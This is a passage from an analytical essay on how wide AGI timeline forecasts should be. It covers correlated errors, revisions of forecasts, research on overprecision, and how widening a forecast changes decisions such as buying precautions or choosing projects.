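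effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

With 12 questions and a correlation of one half, the effective number is 1.8. However many questions we add, it never exceeds 2.

Misses on one side are therefore weaker evidence of bias than they seem. If the medians are right and the errors are unrelated, all 12 results will fall on the same side of their medians once in 2,048 cases. If the medians are right but the errors are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, this happens about 15% of the time. For four questions, the number of AI outcomes in the tournament, the same correlation raises the chance from 12.5% to 40%.

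The grade for *AI 2027* shows the same problem. Seven of its 15 quantitative predictions concerned computing power. Giving all 15 equal weight raises the estimated pace from about 65% to a mean of 75% or a median of 84%. The authors preferred to average by category because they are less uncertain about how much computing power companies will have than about what AI will be able to do with it.

A surprise that affects many benchmarks at once still matters for AGI forecasts, perhaps more than a surprise confined to one benchmark. If a new training method improves almost everything AI does, forecasters have good reason to expect AGI sooner. But they should treat the improvement as one piece of evidence, even if it makes a dozen forecasts wrong.

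### From test scores to AGI dates

A forecaster can predict next year's benchmark scores very well and still have a poor AGI timeline, because the date of AGI also depends on how far today's AI is from it. Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil disagree about that distance, and according to Epoch AI, a crucial difference between them is how much they think benchmark progress reflects progress towards human-level AI. Higher scores won't settle their disagreement if both expected the scores to rise.

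The results of the 2025 survey fit this explanation. About half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The benchmark questions were scored on a scale from around −6 to 2, with higher scores being better. This group averaged −0.014, and those who expected such machines later averaged +0.059, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute likewise found almost no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risks.

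A simple model shows how little the width of benchmark forecasts can tell us. Let the time until AGI be the remaining distance divided by the pace of progress. On the log scale, if errors in the two are unrelated:

variance of the waiting time = variance of the distance + variance of the pace

Suppose a forecaster's standard deviation is 1 for the distance and 0.2 for the pace, which gives a total of √(1 + 0.04), or 1.02. If resolved benchmark questions show that the standard deviation for the pace should have been twice as large, at 0.4, the total rises to 1.08. The AGI range then becomes only about 6% wider on the log scale, so doubling it to match the benchmark correction would be a large overcorrection.

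Evidence that progress is faster than expected would change the median more. In the panel's 2026 survey, experts gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, and the middle half of the forecast ran from 2039 to 2065. These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100 and that most panelists agree it has arrived. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on nearly all the non-physical tasks in their jobs, at no more than five times the cost. If progress were 1.5 times as fast as the experts assumed, and they were right about how much progress AGI still requires, the median would move to about 2042, which is already inside their range.

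Cotra doesn't automatically apply her own correction to her more extreme forecasts, such as an AI-driven explosion in research. She chose her milestones partly because they were easy to specify, and tasks that are easy to specify tend to be easier for AI. Progress on them may therefore be faster than progress on the less clearly defined work that AGI would have to do.

### Dates that keep moving

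A revised AGI date reflects a change of mind and doesn't prove that the old date was wrong, though forecasters often treat it as proof. We can't tell which date was closer until AGI arrives. Even a perfect forecast should move as time passes. If A's median is 4 years and AGI hasn't arrived by then, A's median should move to 5.8 years after the original forecast was made, even if A has learned nothing else.

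Some forecasters have also partly reversed their recent revisions. FutureSearch (2026) tracked when three *AI 2027* authors expected a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task as well as the best engineer at an AGI company, but much faster and more cheaply. All three moved their medians later during 2025. In early 2026, two of them, Kokotajlo and Lifland, moved back towards their earlier dates. The 2025 revisions therefore don't prove that the original dates were too early.

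Over a longer period, forecasts have mostly moved earlier. Sarma and colleagues report that Metaculus forecasts for a weaker and a stronger definition of AGI moved from about 50 years away to five. In a large survey of researchers, the median date for human-level AI moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. These forecasters see much of the same news, though, so their shifts are not fully independent.

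Revisions can still help test whether a forecast's range is too narrow before AGI arrives. If forecasters use new information correctly, they shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision. If they forecast the log of the waiting time from a fixed date, the sum of the squared changes in their expected value, plus the squared error of their final forecast, should on average equal the variance they originally stated. A forecaster who states a narrow range and then makes several large revisions has probably understated the uncertainty.

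Over three months, for example, Kokotajlo revised his date for fully automated coding, shortening the wait from about 3.9 years to 2.5, measured from December 2025. The square of that change on the log scale is 0.20. A's range of 2 to 8 years has a variance of 0.29, so one such revision would account for two thirds of it, and two would exceed it. The early half of Kokotajlo's range for expert-level AI, a different threshold, implies a variance of about 1.2, enough for about six revisions of that size. His large revisions are therefore compatible with a range as wide as his but would be hard to reconcile with A's.

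### Which results would separate width from aim

The evidence that AI forecasters' medians are wrong is currently stronger than the evidence that their ranges need to be stretched by a large factor, at least for forecasts a few years ahead. The superforecasters' four AI results all fell on the same side of their medians, and the only large set of graded 80% intervals contained the results nearly 80% of the time. Carlini's survey is the main evidence for a large stretch, and its first questions resolve in 2027. None of this evidence tests whether ranges that extend for decades are wide enough.

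Better evidence would come from forecasters who gave 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for the same quantities over many years. If their ranges were too narrow, too many results would fall below the 10th percentile and above the 90th, whereas if their medians were too high or too low, most results would fall on one side of the median. If the surprises of different years are mostly unrelated, one question a year for ten years could reveal more about a forecaster's bias than fifty benchmark questions in a single year. Questions about revenue, employment and electricity would also help, because benchmark scores can rise without corresponding changes in all of these.

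The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he affirms it, the odds that the experts had the better forecast rise by a factor of 9. If he doesn't, the result will do little to settle the disagreement, because the odds favouring the superforecasters rise by only about 9%.

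## What a wide forecast is worth to someone who must decide

Governments and funders have to act on the forecasts they have now, without waiting until 2030 to find out whose were better. They usually need to know whether the chance of AGI by some date is high enough to justify doing something, and rarely need to know the year in which it will arrive. Even a forecast of 3 to 100 years may therefore be more useful than it sounds, although critics of widening say that a very wide forecast gives decision-makers nothing to act on.

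### Why people like narrow ranges

People often prefer a narrow range that misses the truth to a wide one that contains it. Yaniv and Foster, in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995), ran three studies in which people ranked estimates by preference. One question asked how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987. Respondents saw two estimates, 140–150 and 50–300, and learned that the correct answer was 159. Although only the wide range contained the answer, 90% preferred the narrow one.

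Yaniv and Foster think people weigh how informative an estimate is against how accurate it is, and judge accuracy by the size of the error relative to the width:

normalized error = (truth − midpoint) / width

By this measure, a range of 120–140 is wrong by about 1.5 times its width and a range of 130–132 by 14 times, so people may forgive the first more easily. In the UN example, however, some respondents may have chosen the narrow range because its centre was slightly closer to the truth. Its midpoint is 145, which is 14 too low, while the midpoint of the wide range is 175, which is 16 too high.

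Preferring the narrow range makes sense for many purposes. Someone who puts out one chair per country would be 9 chairs short if they relied on the top of the narrow range, and would have 141 too many if they relied on the top of the wide one. The wide range would be the better guide if a single missing chair were a disaster.

Forecasters also have a reason to please their audience. Yaniv and Foster point out that listeners can reward an informative forecast immediately, but can reward an accurate one only when they learn the truth, which for AGI could take decades. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) found that people who could choose how precise to be often gave answers more precise than their confidence justified, especially when they knew little. Some answered "don't know" instead when that was allowed.

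But even badly calibrated ranges can be informative. In Yaniv and Foster's 1997 study, the people who answered casually could choose how finely to answer each question. If they had used the finest scale for every question, they would have been right 5% of the time. On the questions where they chose that scale, they were right 56% of the time, so they evidently chose it when they knew more. In the group that gave 95% ranges, the correlation between width and error averaged 0.76. This may be partly because answers that run into the thousands tend to have both wide ranges and large errors. Multiplying all of someone's ranges by the same factor would preserve the information in their relative widths.

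Listeners don't always dislike uncertainty, either. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) tested whether people would choose an advisor's forecast over their own. In all but one of the studies that tested this, people were at least somewhat more likely to choose the advisor's forecast when it came with a confidence interval, though the difference wasn't always statistically significant.

### Guesses and probabilities

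Mandelkern and his co-author, Kevin Dorst, argue that giving a narrow range can be reasonable. In their example, Joe has a 45% chance of winning an election for mayor, Don has 35% and Ron has 20%. If a friend asks who will win, "Joe" is a natural answer, even though he will probably lose. "Joe or Don" is more likely to be true but rules out only one candidate. Their measure of how good a guess is amounts to:

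value = chance that the guess is true × *J*^(share of the possible answers it rules out)

Here *J* measures how much the speaker cares about being informative. "Joe" is worth 0.45 × *J*^(2/3) and "Joe or Don" is worth 0.8 × *J*^(1/3), so "Joe" is the better guess once *J* exceeds about 6. Dorst and Mandelkern simulated people who had perfectly calibrated beliefs but chose their answers this way. The ranges these people gave were already too narrow when *J* was 3 or 4.

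This theory predicts that people will be less overprecise when asked for probabilities. If we ask for the population of the United Kingdom, "60 to 80 million" rules out more answers than "50 to 100 million". If we ask how likely it is to be above 60 million, "95%" rules out no more answers than "50%", so the speaker has no reason to exaggerate their confidence.

Dorst and Mandelkern argue that genuine 90% ranges would be useless in everyday conversation, because a dinner guest would have to say "between 5 and 8" instead of "5:30ish". One commenter replied that nobody wants dinner guests to do this, and that people only need to widen their ranges when someone specifically asks for 90%. Dorst largely agreed.

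Another commenter argued that narrow ranges would still be irrational if people understood the question and earned more for being calibrated. Dorst answered that most studies don't pay people in a way that rewards honest ranges. If the payment depends only on getting nine ranges out of ten right, people can earn it by giving nine ranges from zero to infinity and one that is obviously wrong. The interval score would prevent this because an infinite range gets an infinitely bad score.

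Even if guesses are reasonable, a planner needs probabilities. "Joe" may be the best answer to a friend's question, but if Don would cancel a builder's contract, the builder needs to know that Don has a 35% chance. Someone who says that AGI will arrive "between 2028 and 2030" may also be guessing sensibly, but a government can't tell from this how likely AGI is within 5 years. It would do better to ask for the speaker's probability than to try to infer it by multiplying the range by a factor.

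### A precaution with a 10% threshold

Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion, prevents a loss of $10 billion if AGI arrives within 5 years, and achieves nothing otherwise. It is worth buying if the chance of AGI within 5 years is above 10%. A commenter under *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* reasons in a similar way, arguing that a 10% chance of current methods leading to AGI is more than enough to justify the effective altruism movement's work on it.

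Forecasters A and B would answer as follows, with all stretching on the log scale:

| Stretch factor | A's chance of AGI within 5 years | A buys? | B's chance of AGI within 5 years | B buys? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 66% | Yes | 1.6% | No |
| 1.33 | 62% | Yes | 5% | No |
| 1.6 | 60% | Yes | 9% | No |
| 2 | 58% | Yes | 14% | Yes |
| 2.5 | 57% | Yes | 19% | Yes |

No amount of widening can change A's choice, because A's median of 4 years falls before the five-year mark, which keeps the chance of the event happening by then above 50%. B's choice changes once the widening factor exceeds about 1.7. Factors of 1.0 to 1.6, which allow for people not meaning their ranges literally, don't change it, but the larger factors from the laboratory do.

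B could lose money by widening without good reason. If B's original forecast is right, the precaution saves only $160 million on average, so buying it wastes $840 million. If the doubled forecast is right, B misses out on about $400 million by not buying it.

If B isn't sure which forecast is right, B should average the two probabilities, weighted by its confidence in each forecast. The average passes 10% only when B is at least two-thirds confident in the doubled forecast. Under the log score, B should prefer to publish the doubled forecast once the chance that it is right exceeds 28%, when the averaged chance of AGI within 5 years is only 5%. B could therefore have a good reason to publish the wider forecast even when the precaution isn't worth buying.

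Stretching a forecast moves its probabilities towards 50%, so minor precautions look better and major commitments look worse. Suppose a student should abandon a long degree only if AGI is more than 60% likely within 5 years. The student would leave if they trusted A's original forecast but stay if they doubled its spread.

Whether widening a forecast changes a decision also depends on the date in question. Suppose a precaution is worth taking if the chance of AGI within a year exceeds 5%. Doubling the spread of A's forecast raises that chance from 0.5% to 10%, so A would now take the precaution. Mixing A's forecast with a fallback forecast raises it only to 0.65%, which leaves A's choice unchanged. Before relying on the wider forecast, A would need some reason to think AGI could arrive that soon.

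### Acting on a broad timeline

Toby Ord's forecast is very wide, but it is enough to make the five-year decision. He gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within five years, twice the threshold.

In his essay for Forethought, Ord warns officials not to treat a wide range as permission to believe whichever date suits them. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because the experts also say it might not. Waiting for the uncertainty to shrink is no better, since by then there will probably be time only for crude, hasty responses.

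He recommends putting somewhat more effort into preparing for early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because the world will be least prepared then. He thinks governments and academics do too little of this. People who already work on AI safety may do too much, and may be betting on an early date rather than hedging against one.

Ord also wants some plans to allow for AGI arriving late. By 2035, the United States will have held two more presidential elections, and different companies may lead the field. A plan based on today's politicians and technology could be obsolete, but slow projects would have time to grow. For example, Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can in 2009 to encourage people to give more to charity, and more than 10,000 people have since joined.

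His main example is a book, which he estimates takes about 5 years to have a real impact, counting the time to plan, sell, write and publish it. If there is a one in five chance that transformative AI comes first, the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. It is still the better choice if it would do more than 1.25 times as much good as a quick project certain to finish in time.

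The same calculation works for A and B. If a project is worthless once AGI arrives, we divide 1 by the chance that the project finishes first.

| Forecast | Advantage a 5-year project needs | Advantage a 10-year project needs |
|---|---|---|
| A, original | 2.9 times | 22 times |
| A, spread doubled | 2.4 times | 5 times |
| B, original | 1.02 times | 1.2 times |
| B, spread doubled | 1.2 times | 1.5 times |

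Widening hardly affects the choice about the book, but it could change A's mind about a ten-year project. If the project would do 10 times as much good as the alternative, A should reject it under the original forecast and accept it under the doubled one. A's mixture gives nearly the same answer as doubling, because both put the chance of AGI taking more than 10 years at about one in five.

*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* allows that a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its expected value. Ord thinks that loss is easily outweighed if the project would have 10 or 100 times the impact of the alternative. Few projects have so large an advantage, but his argument only requires that some people have such an opportunity.

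### The case for working on early arrival anyway

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt accepts that forecasts should be broad and should guide decisions, but he thinks most people should still focus on early arrival. He gives the full automation of AI research about a 25% chance within 2.5 years and a 50% chance within 5 years.

Greenblatt thinks work on scenarios where AI arrives early achieves more than work on late ones, because fewer people are doing it, the world will have changed less, and the early scenarios are more dangerous. He also expects this work to remain fairly useful if AI arrives late, whereas work designed for a late arrival would be less useful if it arrives early.

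We can compare this argument with Ord's by asking how much more effective the work on early arrival must be. If *p* is the chance of early arrival and each kind of work helps only in its own scenario, a person should choose early work when its advantage exceeds:

(1 − *p*) / *p*

Greenblatt's 50% requires an advantage of more than 1, and Ord's 20% requires more than 4, although they are forecasting somewhat different things. B would need an advantage of 62 with the original forecast and 6 with the doubled one. So two people can agree on a broad timeline and choose different work because they disagree about the advantage. Greenblatt argues that the advantage is large but doesn't estimate it.

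Ord accepts that early work has special advantages, but he objects to telling everyone to choose it, because some people are unusually well placed to build an institution or rise to an influential job over ten years.

Another critic, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the Forethought essay, thinks Ord overestimates how much people are hedging. The critic argues that researchers who study problems other than alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals its developers intend) almost never ask how those problems would be solved if AI came soon. The critic would put more effort into delaying advanced AI.

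### Would a narrower forecast change the plan?

Widening or narrowing a forecast doesn't matter if the same plan is best under every plausible date. Holly Elmore makes a similar argument in *Enough about AI timelines* (2025). She leads PauseAI US, which campaigns to pause development of the most advanced AI. She thinks a good plan shouldn't change with every new forecast, and she has seen people abandon projects that would peak in 2029 to spend months looking for faster, worse ones. Many of them treat the median as a deadline, ignoring both the good a project does along the way and the chance that AGI comes later.

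Miles Brundage, who then worked on policy at OpenAI, argued in *Why AGI timeline research/discourse might be overrated* (2022) that better timelines would be less useful than they seem. He thought most of the necessary actions were the same across a reasonable range of dates.

The commenter tlevin agreed with Elmore that people plan too much around the median, but listed several decisions that a narrower forecast would improve. A political campaigner needs to know whether the current US administration will make the most important decisions about AI. A philanthropist has to decide how quickly to spend, and a student has to decide whether to go to graduate school. The value of technical safety research depends partly on whether the most important AI systems will resemble today's.

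Another commenter, David Manheim, replied that if a government needs a policy for 90% unemployment, it needs the same policy whether that level of unemployment is 5 or 7 years away. Both can be right, because tlevin's examples are mostly about when to act and through whom, while Manheim's is about what the policy should contain.

The $1 billion precaution shows what a narrower forecast might be worth. Suppose a government thinks A and B are equally likely to be right, which gives AGI a 34% chance of arriving within 5 years. It should buy the precaution, for an average net gain of about $2.4 billion. If it could first learn which forecaster was right, it would buy only if A was, and its average net gain would be $2.8 billion, so the wide forecast already provides about 85% of the possible benefit.

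The extra information would be worth far more if the precaution cost $3.4 billion. The government would then expect to break even by buying it, but could gain $1.6 billion on average if it first learned who was right. Research that narrows a timeline is most valuable when the current probability is close to the threshold at which the decision changes.

### What to publish

A forecaster who wants to correct for overprecision should publish both the original forecast and the corrected one. Readers with a better estimate of the right correction can then apply their own, and nobody will widen the same forecast twice by accident. The forecaster should also give the reason for the correction and the probabilities at dates when people must make decisions.

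B's forecast might look like this:

| For AI as good as top experts at nearly all mental tasks | Original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 16 years | 16 years |
| 80% interval | 8 to 32 years | 6 to 40 years |
| Chance within 5 years | 1.6% | 5% |
| Chance within 10 years | 19% | 26% |
| Chance within 30 years | 88% | 81% |
| Reason for the change | None | Stretch of 1.33, halfway (in variance) between factors of 1.0 and 1.6 drawn from laboratory studies of other people |

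The last row shows readers that the correction doesn't come from B's own record or from news about AI. If B later grades 20 resolved forecasts and finds they needed no widening, readers will know which part to remove.

Publishing the original forecasts also preserves the differences in a forecaster's confidence between answers. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that people see more expertise in advisors whose confidence varies between predictions. This cue could mislead them, since an advisor can vary their confidence without knowing anything. But if the variation reflects real knowledge, widening every forecast hides some of that knowledge by making the probabilities more alike.

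Most audiences won't read a table. A commenter under Ord's essay suggests giving the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, which American universities already use to report admission test scores. Another commenter doubts that most of their friends would understand three numbers. For such readers, a single probability tied to a familiar date, such as the next election, may be easier to use than a range.

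### Plans that work across many dates

Sometimes a planner can choose a plan that does fairly well whenever AGI arrives. Suppose a funder scores three plans out of 10:

| Plan | AGI within 5 years | AGI later |
|---|---|---|
| Designed for early arrival | 10 | 2 |
| Designed for late arrival | 0 | 10 |
| Flexible | 7 | 7 |

The flexible plan has the highest average score when the chance of early arrival is between 30% and 62.5%. The early plan is narrowly better at A's original 66%, and the flexible plan is better at the stretched 58%. If A isn't sure whether to stretch, the flexible plan is a good choice, because it scores only 0.3 points lower on average than the early plan if the original forecast is right. A funder who gives A and B equal weight should also choose it.

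B should not choose the flexible plan. The late plan scores 9.8 on average under B's original forecast and 8.6 under the doubled one, so B would give up between 1.6 and 2.8 points to protect against something B considers unlikely. A person minimizing the largest possible regret would still choose the flexible plan, whatever the probabilities, because it never scores more than 3 points below the best plan. Ord likewise warns against minimizing regret. Someone may feel foolish when AI makes years of work obsolete, but the work may still have been the best bet.

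Greenblatt criticizes a different cautious rule, which is to act only if an action looks good at every plausible probability. He argues that an honest range of plausible probabilities often runs from nearly 0 to nearly 1, so the rule would forbid almost everything. He prefers to act on a best estimate that accounts for the chance of being wrong, with extra caution where a mistake could do great harm.

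It can also be hard to tell whether a plan is flexible. In a comment on Elmore's post, Michael Dickens argues that slowing AI development works in more scenarios than any other plan. Another commenter cites the researcher Carl Shulman's argument that campaigning for a pause too early could spoil the chance of getting one when it matters most. Elmore replies that an early campaign gives people longer to get used to the idea, and that a movement gains influence by using the influence it has. If Shulman is right, the value of the campaign depends heavily on when AGI arrives, so people who choose it still need a timeline.

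A group can cover many dates even if no single member does. Ord would have some people specialize in what they can achieve this year and others in institutions that take a decade to build. The funder could support both specialized plans instead of the flexible one, but in this example an even split would average only 5 points if AGI came early and 6 if it came late. Splitting the money makes sense if the first grants to each plan achieve much more than the last ones.
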